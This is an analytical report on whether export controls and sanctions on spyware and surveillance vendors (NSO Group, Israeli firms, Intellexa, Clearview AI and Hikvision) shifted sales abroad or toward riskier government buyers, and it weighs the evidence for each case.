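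The company considered other options. In January 2022 Integrity Labs, a Delaware firm, proposed investing $300 million, taking control and limiting sales to the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Hulio instead suggested moving the engineers and the Pegasus code into a new company that the listing would not cover, which a large US defence contractor might own. Neither plan went ahead. In August 2022 Hulio stepped down, and NSO said it would lay off 100 of its 700 employees and focus on selling to members of NATO, according to OCCRP's *Israel* (2022). The focus on NATO was close to the reverse of what Hulio had proposed nine months earlier, but the announcement does not show which contracts NSO went on to sign.

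Much less is known about NSO's sales after that. The lenders restructured the company and in March 2023 transferred it to a holding company owned by Lavie, according to Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*. BRG's refusal presumably no longer had any effect. Under Lavie, NSO stopped losing money and roughly broke even, or perhaps made a small profit. The job cuts and new contracts may each explain some of the improvement, but outsiders cannot check who signed the contracts. NSO's January 2026 transparency report names no country where the company operates, according to TechCrunch's *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*.

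Infected phones are the other possible source of evidence. They can show that someone is using Pegasus, but not when the customer bought it. In June 2026, Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said that a new campaign linked to NSO had targeted fewer than 10 people, mostly in Jordan and Lebanon, according to Jungco (2026), in *Meta*. In September, *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reported the first Pegasus infection that year to be forensically confirmed by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Israel had approved sales to Serbia over the years, according to Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now, whom Panagiotopoulos cites. An infection there in 2026 could therefore come from a contract that predates the cash crisis.

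### American owners and the attempt to return to the US

In October 2025, US investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds agreed to buy NSO for several tens of millions of dollars. Calcalist expected the deal to clear the company's debt of roughly $500 million. If it did, the new owners are under much less pressure to accept any customer who can pay quickly. NSO confirmed the takeover and said that Israeli authorities, including the defence ministry, would continue to regulate the company, according to heise's *US investors take over spyware manufacturer NSO Group*.

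The next month NSO named David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, as its chairman. Kabri writes in *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group* that executives hoped the new ownership would help get the company off the Entity List and back into business in the United States. Friedman has said he will use his ties to the Trump administration to recruit US law enforcement agencies as customers.

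NSO had been lobbying in Washington for years with little success. Panagiotopoulos puts its lobbying fees at $7.6 million or more between 2020 and 2024, and at least $190,000 in 2025. In November 2023 its lawyers urgently requested a meeting with Secretary of State Antony Blinken, citing the recent Hamas attack on Israel (Dickinson, 2023). In May 2025 National Security Council officials turned away NSO's lobbyists, complaining that the company had not been open about why it wanted a meeting. Approaches from Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office also failed.

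Panagiotopoulos suggests that a new US corporate structure could make the listing redundant, since the Entity List covers only foreign companies. But American ownership may not be enough to sell to the US government, because an executive order of March 2023 separately restricts the government's own use of commercial spyware. The Trump administration reportedly does not plan to rescind it.

NSO's conduct since the takeover may also count against it. A US court order that took effect on 28 January 2026 bars the company from targeting WhatsApp and its users. According to The Wire, Meta alleged in a June 2026 filing that NSO had since set up WhatsApp accounts for testing and sent malicious links to users in February and April. Meta wants the court to hold NSO in contempt. Citizen Lab researcher John Scott-Railton said NSO was making an excellent case for why it should "stay sanctioned", according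 to Citizen Lab's *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting* (2026).

WhatsApp (2026) still described NSO as blacklisted when it announced the contempt request on 8 June. No news of NSO's removal from the Entity List had appeared by early December 2026, five years after the listing took effect.

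## Firms and engineers move to where the rules are looser

In November 2021, as NSO was running out of cash, Israel's defence ministry cut the number of countries to which local companies could most easily sell spyware and other cyber tools from 102 to 37. Orbach (2021) reported in *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE* that the shorter list left out Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Mexico and Morocco. Within 18 months, several of NSO's Israeli competitors had closed or left the spyware business. People in the industry warned that engineers were taking their skills to countries where nobody would check the customers.

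If they were right, Israel's restriction led to relocation, though firms and engineers also move for other reasons.

### What the list changed

An Israeli company selling defence equipment used to need a marketing licence before it showed a product to a foreign customer, and then an export licence once it had negotiated a deal. In 2017 the ministry announced that it would drop the marketing licence requirement for hundreds of unclassified products, including cyber tools, when the customer was in one of 102 approved countries, according to a summary by the Maryland/Israel Development Center (2017). The ministry confirmed in Israel Hayom's *Israel eases rules on cyber weapons exports despite criticism* (2019) that companies still needed an export licence.

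Shortening the list meant that vendors had to ask permission before pitching to the 65 or so countries removed from it, but it did not formally ban sales there. The Record's *Israel restricts cyberweapons export list by two-thirds, from 102 to 37 countries* includes an update explaining that vendors could still sell to countries off the list with a special permit. The 37 countries on the list included every EU member except Poland and Hungary, as well as the United States, Canada, Japan and India.

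The ministry also tightened the declaration that a government must sign before buying an Israeli system. *Israel tightens cyber export supervision, ahead of US Summit for Democracy* (Kogosowski, 2021) describes the new terms. The buyer may use the system only against terrorism and serious crime, defined as offences that carry at least six years in prison. Criticism of the state does not in itself count as terrorism. The penalties for breaking the terms include shutting the system down.

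Vendors expected the ministry to judge sales outside the list case by case, but by April 2022 they had found that it was approving almost none, according to Globes' *Export controls strangling Israel's cyberattack industry*. In practice, a change to the first stage of licensing worked much like a ban on new sales to most of the world's governments. Reviews that normally took about 45 days dragged on for months, and officials sometimes cancelled existing permits before they expired. The ministry may have been strict even with some countries on the list. A year later Globes named India among the countries for which the ministry had refused licences.

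### What happened to the companies

Eighteen companies applied for permission to market abroad in 2021 and six in 2022, according to an industry source quoted in Calcalist's April 2023 article *Is Israeli spyware a dying sector?* The shorter list meant that more sales needed a marketing licence, so the number of applicants should have held steady or risen if the industry had not changed. Some companies had closed, but others may have stopped applying because they expected a refusal. Israel Hayom's *How the US led to Israel's offensive cyber collapse* later gave the same figures as the number of companies operating in Israel, a stronger claim than the original source made.

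Calcalist and Globes reported what became of several companies:

| Company | What happened | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nemesis | Closed in April 2022 | The ministry refused licences for South America and Africa, and the company could not cover its salaries |
| Ace Labs, part of Cognyte | Closed in June 2022 and laid off dozens of people | None specific to the company |
| QuaDream | Closed in April 2023, after shrinking from about 70 employees to 35 or 40 | No new licences, then public exposure |
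| KELA | Moved from spying tools to defensive intelligence, mainly for banks | None specific to the company |
| Cyberbit | Stopped offensive work and turned to cyber defence | None specific to the company |
| Candiru | Stayed open but lost 12 of its 30 researchers, most of them to companies abroad | A continuous crisis after its US listing |

QuaDream was the largest company to close. It had at least ten customers and had reportedly sold to Ghana and Saudi Arabia. When the Pegasus scandal broke in July 2021, QuaDream tried to win over governments that no longer wanted to deal with NSO. Its sales team visited Morocco within days of reports that Moroccan intelligence had used Pegasus.

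Responding to a former employee's claim in a labour court, QuaDream blamed the regulator's cut from 102 countries to 37 for a severe financial crisis across the industry. This on-the-record statement is more useful than an anonymous complaint, but a company defending itself over job losses has a reason to blame someone else. QuaDream also told the court that a separate setback in November 2022 had hurt its cash flow. In April 2023, Microsoft and Citizen Lab published evidence that QuaDream's customers had spied on journalists, activists and politicians. The company ceased operations about a week later. One industry source told Calcalist that the managers wanted to shut it before the United States could blacklist it.

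The clearest count of people who moved is for Candiru, but Israel's export list may not have been the main reason they did. Calcalist dates the company's troubles from the US decision to put it on the Entity List alongside NSO. Israel Hayom's sources say employees of listed companies resigned because they feared visa bans or even arrest warrants. The two governments acted in the same month, so the effects of the US listing are hard to separate from those of Israel's licensing change.

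If most of Candiru's 12 departing researchers went abroad, the country lost at least seven people who find the software flaws that let spyware into a phone. That would be a notable share, since one of Israel Hayom's sources put the number of such specialists in the whole country at perhaps a few dozen. Calcalist's sources say that foreign companies pay these specialists up to $1 million a year.

Globes reported in 2023 that dozens of spyware developers and researchers were believed to have left Israel in the previous couple of years for Greece, Cyprus, North Macedonia, Singapore and the UAE. Hundreds of people had lost their jobs in the same period, so most of those who lost jobs probably did not leave to build spyware elsewhere. The government's overhaul of the judiciary also gave some of those who left a political reason to go.

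KELA and Cyberbit stayed in business and stopped selling offensive tools, as a regulator would hope. However, Calcalist's reporting does not establish that the licensing change led either company to stop.

### Intellexa was already abroad

Israeli newspapers most often name Intellexa as the company that gained from the tightening. It sells spyware called Predator, which competes with Pegasus. Its founder, Tal Dilian, a former commander of a technology unit in Israeli military intelligence, ran the business from Greece. Intellexa reportedly handled sales from North Macedonia, which is outside the EU. In April 2022 Globes listed Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Oman among Intellexa's customers, all countries for which Israel no longer issued permits.

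Later research supports this. Recorded Future, a US company that looks for the servers used to run spyware, believed that customers in at least 11 countries were using Predator. Its report *Predator Spyware Operators Rebuild Multi-Tier Infrastructure to Target Mobile Devices* names Saudi Arabia, Oman and Egypt in the Middle East, Angola and Botswana in southern Africa, and Indonesia, the Philippines, Mongolia and Kazakhstan in Asia, along with Armenia and Trinidad and Tobago. None of these was on Israel's list of 37 countries.

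But Dilian did not leave because of that list. Calcalist describes Intellexa as one of several companies that Israelis had already set up abroad. Predator was already in use when Citizen Lab published its research on it in December 2021, a month after the cut. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) reports that Bangladesh bought surveillance technology from an Intellexa reseller in 2021.

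Intellexa is therefore weak evidence that the 2021 restriction caused a vendor to relocate. The restriction could still have led customers who could no longer buy from Israel to buy from Intellexa instead, which would be substitution, and led engineers who had lost their jobs in Israel to join the company. Testing this would require the dates of Intellexa's contracts, which the company does not publish. A Predator contract also does not have to replace an Israeli one, because some governments bought from both sources. *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) cites a case in which Egyptian operators were using Pegasus and Predator on the same opposition politician's phone at once.

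A company that wants to follow Intellexa abroad also has to leave behind the code it developed in Israel, because Israeli law treats knowledge of software flaws and the tools that exploit them as controlled exports. One executive told Globes that "within five minutes you can open a company abroad". Rebuilding a working phone-hacking system takes far longer, although engineers who have built one before can presumably do it faster the second time.

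### US sanctions on a vendor outside Israel

Intellexa was no longer subject to Israeli licensing after it left Israel, but other governments could still penalise it. The United States added it to the Entity List in 2023, according to Dark Reading's *Commercial Spyware Use Roars Back Despite Sanctions* (2024). In March 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned two people and five organisations linked to the company. Treasury sanctions are harsher than the Entity List because they generally freeze a target's US assets and forbid Americans to deal with it at all.

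Predator activity then seemed to fall. By September 2024 the servers were back, with changes that made it harder to tell which country was using them, according to Recorded Future's *Predator Spyware Infrastructure Returns Following Exposure and Sanctions* (2024). Recorded Future linked the new activity to customers in Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. That month the Treasury sanctioned more people connected to the company.

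The pattern continued in 2025. Recorded Future's *Predator Still Active, with New Client and Corporate Links Identified* reported another resurgence and a customer in Mozambique, which researchers had not previously linked to Predator. More than half of the customers it had identified were in Africa. In December, the company's researchers described a network of firms that helped deliver the product. They said one firm with Czech links had shipped Intellexa products to clients, and that firms in Kazakhstan and the Philippines appeared to have imported them. Recorded Future (2025) calls this an expanding footprint.

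These findings come from servers and shipping records rather than contracts, so a drop in visible servers could mean that customers stopped using Predator or that Intellexa hid the servers better. The Record's *Researchers find Predator spyware is being used in several countries, including Iraq* gives the same warning about an apparent slowdown in 2025. It is safe to conclude that the sanctions did not close Intellexa. They may have driven away customers, and they probably raised its costs, since it had to rebuild its servers.

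On 30 December 2025 the Treasury removed Merom Harpaz, Andrea Gambazzi and Sara Hamou from the sanctions list, according to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*. US officials had described Harpaz as a top executive, said Hamou provided managerial services, and alleged that Gambazzi's company held the distribution rights to Predator. The official reason, Satter reported for Reuters, was that all three had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. Dilian stayed on the list. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) objected in a letter to the Treasury and State secretaries that the removals came without a briefing, weeks after Google had warned that Intellexa was evading restrictions and still selling.

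Two months later, a Greek court convicted Dilian and three other people linked to Intellexa of offences that included illegal access to computer systems. They face up to eight years in prison, according to *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026). Thanasis Koukakis, a Greek journalist whose phone Predator had infected, waited almost five years for the ruling. Greece had been a convenient base for Intellexa, but prosecutors there eventually brought charges against people whom Israel's export licensing had not reached.

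### Resellers and the limits of market data

The broadest public record of the spyware trade comes from the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. Roberts, Herr and colleagues (2024) mapped 435 entities in 42 countries in *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*. Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025) updated that work in *Mythical Beasts*, which covers 561 entities in 46 countries between 1992 and 2024. They conclude that the market is growing and that moves between jurisdictions remain common.

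The count that rose from 435 to 561 includes people, investors and suppliers as well as spyware vendors, so the rise does not mean that the number of spyware companies grew by as much. Of the 130 entities that Graham and colleagues added, 55 were individuals, 34 were investors and only four were vendors. Just 43 dated from 2024, and the rest had existed earlier but had escaped notice. The researchers also counted a company as active in 2024 if they found no sign of activity but no record of its closure either, which could hide the kind of quiet shutdown that followed Israel's tightening. The data are weakest for Israel and the UAE, two countries that matter a great deal here, because their public company registers hold little information.

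A foreign office does not prove that a vendor was escaping a regulator. Feldstein and Kot report that spyware companies have set up in EU states known for weak enforcement of export controls, and they cite Intellexa's presence in Cyprus, Greece and Malta. But an office inside the EU can also make it easier to sell to European customers, according to the Atlantic Council's first study, as quoted by Dark Reading. Candiru has changed its name four times and now trades as Saito Tech, which can confuse researchers and customers even if no engineers move.

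A vendor can also stay where it is and sell through an intermediary. Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold distinguish between brokers and resellers. Brokers buy software flaws, or the tools that exploit them, and sell them on, while resellers repackage a finished product and often add training and technical support. Either can bring a vendor customers that it could not legally serve or did not want to deal with openly.

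In 2017, when Israel was loosening its own controls, QuaDream set up such a company, InReach Technologies, to promote its products outside Israel, reportedly to get around EU export rules. In the Bangladeshi purchase of 2021, Intellexa's reseller Passitora sold the technology to another intermediary, Toru Group, a Swiss company operating from the British Virgin Islands. An earlier Bangladeshi purchase, in 2018, went through resellers in Hungary and Thailand because Bangladesh forbids direct trade with Israel. All these routes existed before the ministry shortened its list, so finding a similar arrangement after 2021 would not show that the tightening caused it.

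Intermediaries also make spyware more expensive. People in the industry told the researchers that each broker adds 10–15% to the price of an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw. After three brokers, the buyer would pay a third to a half more than the original price. Some poorer governments may stop buying at that price, so a restriction that forces sales through resellers can reduce sales even if it doesn't stop them.

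This research relies heavily on anonymous interviews and two expert roundtables, held in November and December 2025. Some interviewees work as intermediaries and can explain how the trade works, but the study doesn't estimate how many sales would have been lost to export controls without resellers.

### Whether relocation cancelled the gain

Most of the evidence for an exodus from Israel comes from unnamed executives who wanted more licences, and so had a reason to warn that strict controls drive dangerous skills abroad. They may be right, but they give few details that anyone could check. One told Calcalist that at meetings in the defence ministry "everyone was talking about moving abroad", which is evidence only that people discussed moving. Another told Israel Hayom that Israeli specialists in Barcelona, Singapore, Cyprus, Malta and Dubai were selling comparable products without any oversight,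 but the article does not identify a sale.

Industry sources also disagreed. One warned Calcalist against blaming the licensing change for every closure. He argued that QuaDream had been a real success before its market dried up, but that the other companies had not done especially well and had suffered from internal conflicts. If they would have failed anyway, the restriction is not responsible for ending their sales or for where their staff went next. Another senior figure welcomed the change and thought selling to dictatorships was wrong.

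Official export figures do not show whether Israeli spyware sales collapsed, because the defence ministry counts spyware in a much broader category of intelligence, information and cyber systems. Globes put that category at about 4% of defence exports in 2021, or $450 million. The share rose to 6% of more than $12.5 billion in 2022, or roughly $750 million, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports*, although spyware vendors were complaining that year of being starved of business. By 2025 it had fallen to 2% of $19.2 billion, or about $380 million, according to the ministry's *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026). Sales of other products in the category could easily have hidden a collapse in spyware sales in 2022, and the later fall may have had nothing to do with spyware.

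Feldstein and Kot are more pessimistic about the world market. They argue that the collapse of individual vendors has done little to reduce global sales because governments switch to other suppliers, as many did after Germany's FinFisher and Italy's Hacking Team declined. Their inventory lists 74 governments known to have bought spyware or phone-extraction tools between 2011 and 2023. The count is cumulative, so it could not have fallen even if sales had.

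Relocation would have cancelled the gain only if the leakage rate were at least 1. When a government that can no longer buy from QuaDream buys Predator instead, the buyer and the people it spies on are the same. The second sale is probably somewhat worse, because Israel can at least threaten to shut down a system that a buyer misuses. But Israel had licensed sales to harsh governments for years, and its supervision did not prevent the abuses that led to the tightening. If the harm per sale is similar, the restriction achieved nothing only if nearly every lost sale reappeared elsewhere. Nobody has shown replacement on that scale, or traced what QuaDream's former customers bought next.

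The leakage rate could still be higher than that, because an engineer who joins a foreign vendor improves its product for all its customers, including governments that Israel would never have approved. Calcalist points out that vendors build exported Israeli spyware so that it cannot attack targets in Israel or the United States, and a company in Dubai or Singapore may see no reason to do the same. Globes' sources feared that the knowledge would pass from such places to China and Iran. They gave no example, but a single transfer could outweigh the benefit of many prevented sales, and it might stay secret for years.

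On the available evidence, the tightening probably prevented more harm than it moved abroad. It helped close at least two vendors that sold, or wanted to sell, mainly outside the established democracies, and the best-known vendor abroad had left Israel before the tightening began. The estimate is weakest on how many engineers moved abroad.

Israel may soon loosen its rules again. In November 2025 the defence ministry's director general approved plans to greatly expand the list of countries exempt from marketing licences for unclassified products (Israel Ministry of Defense, *Israel MOD Advances Major Reform to Boost Defense Exports*, 2025). In August 2026 a parliamentary committee approved the first stage, which only speeds up applications; the longer list was still to come (Calcalist, *Israel moves to accelerate defense exports as global arms competition intensifies*). The ministry has not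 said whether the new exemptions will cover spyware.

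## Vendors concentrate on the buyers still open to them

A vendor that loses a class of customer can also stay in its current markets and sell more to the buyers it still has. Clearview AI gave up its private customers and later signed a $9.2 million contract with US immigration enforcement. Hikvision, the Chinese company with the world's largest video surveillance business, lost access to US federal buyers and kept growing in poorer countries.

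Both cases look like redirection toward riskier buyers, but the three-part test still requires showing that each involved a new sale, that the restriction caused it, and that it did more harm than the sale it replaced.

### Who used Clearview before it gave up private customers

In early 2020 a source gave journalists internal logs from Clearview that listed about 2,900 institutions in countries including Australia and Saudi Arabia, according to BuzzFeed News, although some had never run a search. More than 200 companies had accounts, including Walmart, Kohl's and Wells Fargo, Techdirt reported.

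State and local police made up most of the paying customers, while most companies were on free trials, according to ID Tech Wire. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was already paying, and its parent department, Homeland Security, had run about 7,500 searches from hundreds of accounts. Clearview's client list also included government agencies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Biometric Update's *Retailers and foreign agencies revealed among Clearview facial biometrics users*, though many organisations on it were only trying the software.

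Companies used Clearview heavily even though few paid for it. BuzzFeed News' *Clearview AI Says It Will No Longer Provide Facial Recognition* reported more than 3,600 searches by the security firm Gavin de Becker and Associates, more than 1,900 by Bank of America and more than 1,700 by the Zellman Group, which advises shops on theft. Together, the three ran nearly as many searches as the Department of Homeland Security.

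The harm from face searches depends on who runs them and how often, regardless of what they pay. Clearview could end a great deal of private searching without losing much money, so it would have little need to replace those customers.

### Clearview left the private market before the ACLU sued

Clearview's private business first came under legal pressure in January 2020, when David Mutnick sued the company in federal court under the Illinois privacy act. In early May, Clearview told the court that it was cancelling all non-government accounts and all accounts in Illinois. It promised to "avoid transacting with non-governmental customers anywhere", hoping to persuade the judge that an injunction was unnecessary, BuzzFeed News reported.

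Some of those customers no longer had contracts with Clearview. Macy's had ended its contract in January, and Zellman said Clearview had cancelled its contract and given it a refund earlier in the year. Clearview also ended a two-year, $49,875 contract with the Chicago police on 1 May but kept seeking police contracts elsewhere, according to ID Tech Wire.

Mutnick's lawsuit can explain, at least in part, why Clearview decided to leave the private market, so early 2020 is the right dividing line for a before-and-after comparison. The ACLU sued about three weeks after Clearview made its promise, too late for its lawsuit to explain the decision.

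The settlement changed little about how Clearview made money. The "No Other Limitations" section of the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* lets Clearview serve contractors of its permitted government customers, so a private firm can still use the database when working for one of those agencies. The nationwide ban on private sales would also lapse if the law changed to permit them.

Clearview agreed to delete face templates it had made before it stopped serving private customers, but it could create them again under the Illinois act's exemptions. It paid $250,000 in legal fees and $50,000 to advertise an opt-out for Illinois residents. Floyd Abrams, one of its lawyers, said the settlement did not stop anything the company was doing at the time, according to Biometric Update.

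One term of the settlement could have reduced risk among Clearview's remaining customers. Clearview agreed to stop giving free trials to individual police officers without their employers' knowledge, according to the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies*. Officers with these trials could search for anyone without a supervisor knowing. But if Abrams was right, Clearview had already ended the practice.

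Ton-That, the chief executive, also planned to sell private companies the matching algorithm without the database, for uses such as opening a door or boarding a plane, where the person has agreed to a face scan. This would be a fairly harmless way to make up lost sales, because the buyer could not use it to identify strangers from their photos on the web.

### Did the settlement lead to the ICE contract?

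In September 2025 ICE's investigative arm, Homeland Security Investigations, signed its $9.2 million contract with Clearview. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *HSI* (2025) lists "identifying, locating, and apprehending suspects" among the stated purposes. The sale happened, which meets the first part of the test.

The second part of the case for displacement fails. ICE was paying Clearview by February 2020, before the company renounced private customers and more than two years before the settlement. The contract expanded that existing relationship, and Clearview had also announced its focus on federal agencies before the settlement.

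Other changes explain the growth at least as well. The database grew from more than 3 billion photos in 2020 to more than 50 billion, which made a match more likely and the service more valuable to any investigator. ICE also had more money to spend. Politico reported in December 2025 that the agency was looking to spend more than $300 million on surveillance technology under the Trump administration, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

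Clearview would have wanted the contract in any case, because it is worth more than 180 times what the Chicago police agreed to pay for two years of access for 30 people. A company with paying retail customers would have had the same reason to pursue it, unless those customers objected to sharing a supplier with ICE. There is little sign that Clearview's retail customers objected, since it served ICE and Macy's at the same time.

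Losing private customers may still have affected Clearview in ways that its contracts do not show. The loss may have freed sales staff to court federal agencies. Clearview also depends more on governments than it would have otherwise, so it may find it harder to refuse a government customer. Showing that either effect led to a particular sale would take internal documents from after 2020.

There is less evidence about foreign governments. The leaked logs include Saudi and Emirati agencies as clients before Clearview left the private market, but the logs end in early 2020, so it is unclear from them whether such customers became more common afterwards.

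Purchasing records can also mislead anyone trying to date a sale. In September 2026 the Bureau of Indian Affairs published a notice seeking six Clearview accounts for missing-person investigations. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the bureau had already been using the service for months, according to its records. A researcher who relied on such notices could date a sale after a restriction even though the agency had started using the product before it.

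ICE now has many surveillance tools besides Clearview. In *Clearview stories*, Cushing and Masnick describe a document leaked in July 2026 that lists tools available across the agency, including facial recognition apps and smartphone location data. If Clearview had refused the contract, ICE might have bought a similar service elsewhere, which limits the extra harm from this sale.

### Are immigration officers riskier buyers than shops?

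Critics of Clearview disagree about which of its customers are the most dangerous. The plaintiffs in the ACLU case included groups that represent undocumented immigrants, sex workers, and survivors of domestic violence and sexual assault. Linda Xóchitl Tortolero, who runs one of the groups, said that misuse of biometric information can threaten survivors' lives. An abusive former partner with an account could use a single photograph to find someone who had moved away and changed their name.

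This was a realistic fear in 2020. Clearview had given free trials to friends and potential political allies as well as to companies, according to BuzzFeed News.

Others thought that selling only to the police made matters worse. When Clearview announced its change of policy, Boing Boing (2020) reproduced a tweet that called the police "violent racist gangs" and mocked the idea that anyone should feel safer. The wording is extreme, but the argument has some force because the police can arrest someone over a false match.

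The ACLU did not regard government agencies as safe customers either. When the client list became public, ACLU lawyer Nathan Freed Wessler called it a "privacy, security, and civil liberties nightmare" and objected to government agents running people's faces against the database (ACLU, 2020). Two years later, he praised a settlement that left most of those agents free to continue. These positions are compatible because Illinois law offered so little leverage over government sales.

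The disagreement is sharpest over undocumented immigrants. The settlement protects them from private searches but not from searches by ICE, which is almost certainly the riskier customer for them. A woman hiding from a violent former partner is probably in more danger from a misused private account than from ICE.

Clearview argues that its government customers do a lot of good because they use the service to identify both victims and perpetrators of trafficking and child abuse. Much depends on oversight, which should be stronger for a federal agency than for a private user. But the American Immigration Council, an advocacy group, reported in December 2025 that Homeland Security was moving functions into large vendors' systems, including Clearview's, where automated decisions are hard to audit. If that is right, government buyers are less accountable than their formal oversight suggests.

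The settlement caused little harm by redirecting the vendor toward ICE, because ICE would very likely have bought the service anyway. This is true even though a typical ICE search probably does more harm than a typical search by a shop.

### Hikvision's foreign sales slowed after the US bans

A 2018 US defence law barred federal agencies from buying equipment from the Chinese camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, starting in August 2019. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put both on the Entity List, along with SenseTime and Megvii, which specialise in facial recognition software. It accused them of involvement in human rights violations against Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

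Only the first step restricted the companies' customers, since the Entity List limits only what the companies can buy. Starting in late 2022, Australia and the United Kingdom decided to remove the two camera makers' products from government sites, according to DW's *China's surveillance tech* (2023). The United States also extended its restrictions to sales and imports more generally.

Hikvision's US sales fell even before the 2018 law took effect. *Hikvision Admits USA Sales Falling* (2019), from the trade publication IPVM, reports that executives told analysts these sales had shrunk in 2018 because of "non-market factors". IPVM expected the company to retreat to small US businesses, which worried less about government action. Hikvision would then be redirecting its sales, but a shop or a dentist's office is not obviously a riskier buyer than a federal agency.

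Redirection on a large scale would probably make sales outside China grow faster after the bans. Hikvision's figures show the opposite:

| Year | Sales outside China (RMB billion) | Growth on previous year | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about 0.6 | n/a | 16.8% |
| 2018 | about 14.2 | 15.9% | 28.5% |
| 2019 | 16.2 | 14.4% | 28.2% |
| 2024 | 26.0 | 8.4% | 28.1% |
| 2025 | 27.2 | 4.7% | 29.4% |

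The shares for 2010 and 2018 come from Chen, writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, and the 2018 growth rate comes from IPVM. The later figures come from Hikvision (2020), SecurityInformed (2025) and Hikvision (2026), or are calculated from them. The 2024 and 2025 figures cover only the company's main business, so they may slightly understate growth since 2019.

Hikvision's foreign sales grew by an average of about 48% a year from 2010 to 2018, though from a very small base, and by about 10% a year from 2019 to 2024. The foreign share of revenue was almost the same in 2024 as in 2018. The slowdown had begun before the bans, and foreign sales rose by 8.6% in the first half of 2020, during the pandemic, according to Platonov (2020), in *China's Surveillance Giant Hikvision's Shares Up 11% Thus Far in 2020*.

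These totals include the United States, but a rough calculation suggests that falling US sales are not hiding faster growth elsewhere. The United States provided about 5% of Hikvision's revenue, or RMB 2.5 billion in 2018, which leaves about RMB 11.7 billion from other foreign countries. If US sales had fallen to zero by 2024, the assumption most favourable to a claim of redirection, sales to the other countries would have grown by about 14% a year. That is below the 15.9% growth of 2018, which shrinking US sales had already reduced.

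A speed-up in developing countries alone is harder to rule out, because sales may also have fallen in Europe and Australia. Developing markets provided more than 70% of foreign sales in 2024, or at least RMB 18 billion, according to SecurityInformed. If the share was close to 70%, sales in those markets grew faster than 15.9% a year after 2018 only if they had made up less than about 53% of foreign sales in 2018, which is possible. Emerging markets were still growing much faster than developed ones in the first quarter of 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Hikvision* (2026).

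### Why Hikvision had other reasons to sell abroad

Even if sales to developing countries did speed up, Hikvision had reasons to expand there unrelated to the bans. The most obvious is price, since its equipment can cost as little as a tenth of what competitors charge, according to a report by the digital rights group Access Now that DW cites. Hikvision also lent or gave equipment to some Latin American governments to try out, opened an assembly plant in Brazil and bought Mexico's largest security systems company. Analysts expected the region's video surveillance market to grow by more than 13% a year, so a vendor could expand quickly there by keeping its market share.

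Weak demand in China gave Hikvision another reason to look abroad. Government orders there fell in 2018, when the company was already selling its own brand in more than 150 countries and regions (Hikvision, 2019). Its 2024 annual report gives the number as more than 180 (Hikvision, 2025). In 2025 its foreign sales rose by RMB 1.2 billion while total revenue stayed flat, so its other sales must have fallen by about the same amount. The foreign share of revenue therefore rose that year partly because those other sales fell.

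Hikvision was also not under the kind of pressure that led NSO's chief executive to propose selling to risky governments. Its profit rose 17% in the quarter before the Entity List announcement, and it had stockpiled components in advance. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that as much as 80% of its sales were insulated from the US measures, according to Macau Daily Times' *Surveillance giant warns of client losses after US curbs* (2019). Hikvision could carry on as before because it lost only part of a market worth 5% of its revenue.

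Hikvision warned that it might lose customers in other countries because of the listing. Some foreign buyers may have worried about the human rights allegations, or doubted that the company could keep getting parts. In that case the US measures would have reduced sales to third countries, much as the duties on Chinese goods did in Bown and Crowley's second study.

Hikvision's results don't show whether the other three companies turned to riskier governments. Dahua is the closest comparison, because it also sells cameras and faced the same ban on federal purchases. The two together held more than a third of the world market in 2021, so the US measures had not driven them out, but market share does not show where they sold their cameras. SenseTime and Megvii differ more from Hikvision, because the 2018 law did not name them. Showing that they turned to riskier governments would require their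 own sales by country before and after 2019.

### Why China's exports lean toward autocracies

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence on who buys this technology. Its 2025 version covers 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries from 2008 to 2021. Chinese exporters made 250 of these deals and US exporters 215. The team started with the sources behind a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report, then searched company websites and news coverage for more deals.

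Counting deals by type of government could mislead, because autocracies tend to be poorer and buy less of every kind of advanced technology. The researchers therefore asked whether a country's exporters were more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies, and compared that difference with the one for other advanced goods, such as robots. They also allowed for the buying country's income and distance from the exporter.

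| Exporter | Tilt toward autocracies and weak democracies, 2008–2021 | Same measure, deals up to 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| China | +22 percentage points (standard error 10) | +17 (standard error 10) |
| United States | −2 (standard error 8) | −23 (standard error 10) |

A positive figure means the exporter was more likely to have a surveillance AI deal with an autocracy or weak democracy than its trade in other advanced goods would suggest. Over the whole period, China's surveillance AI exports tilted toward these governments, while the US figure is too close to zero to indicate a tilt either way.

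Western bans are unlikely to be the main reason for Chinese vendors' tilt toward autocracies, because the tilt was already present in deals up to 2017, before the 2018 law and the listings. The estimate for the full period is somewhat larger, so the tilt may have grown after the bans, but the difference between the two estimates is small compared with their margins of error.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that restrictions on US exports did not drive autocracies to buy from China. Three of the 23 US companies in the data announced limits on sales to autocracies, the first in 2018. If those limits had driven buyers to China, US exports should have shifted toward mature democracies afterwards, but they favored mature democracies more strongly before 2018.

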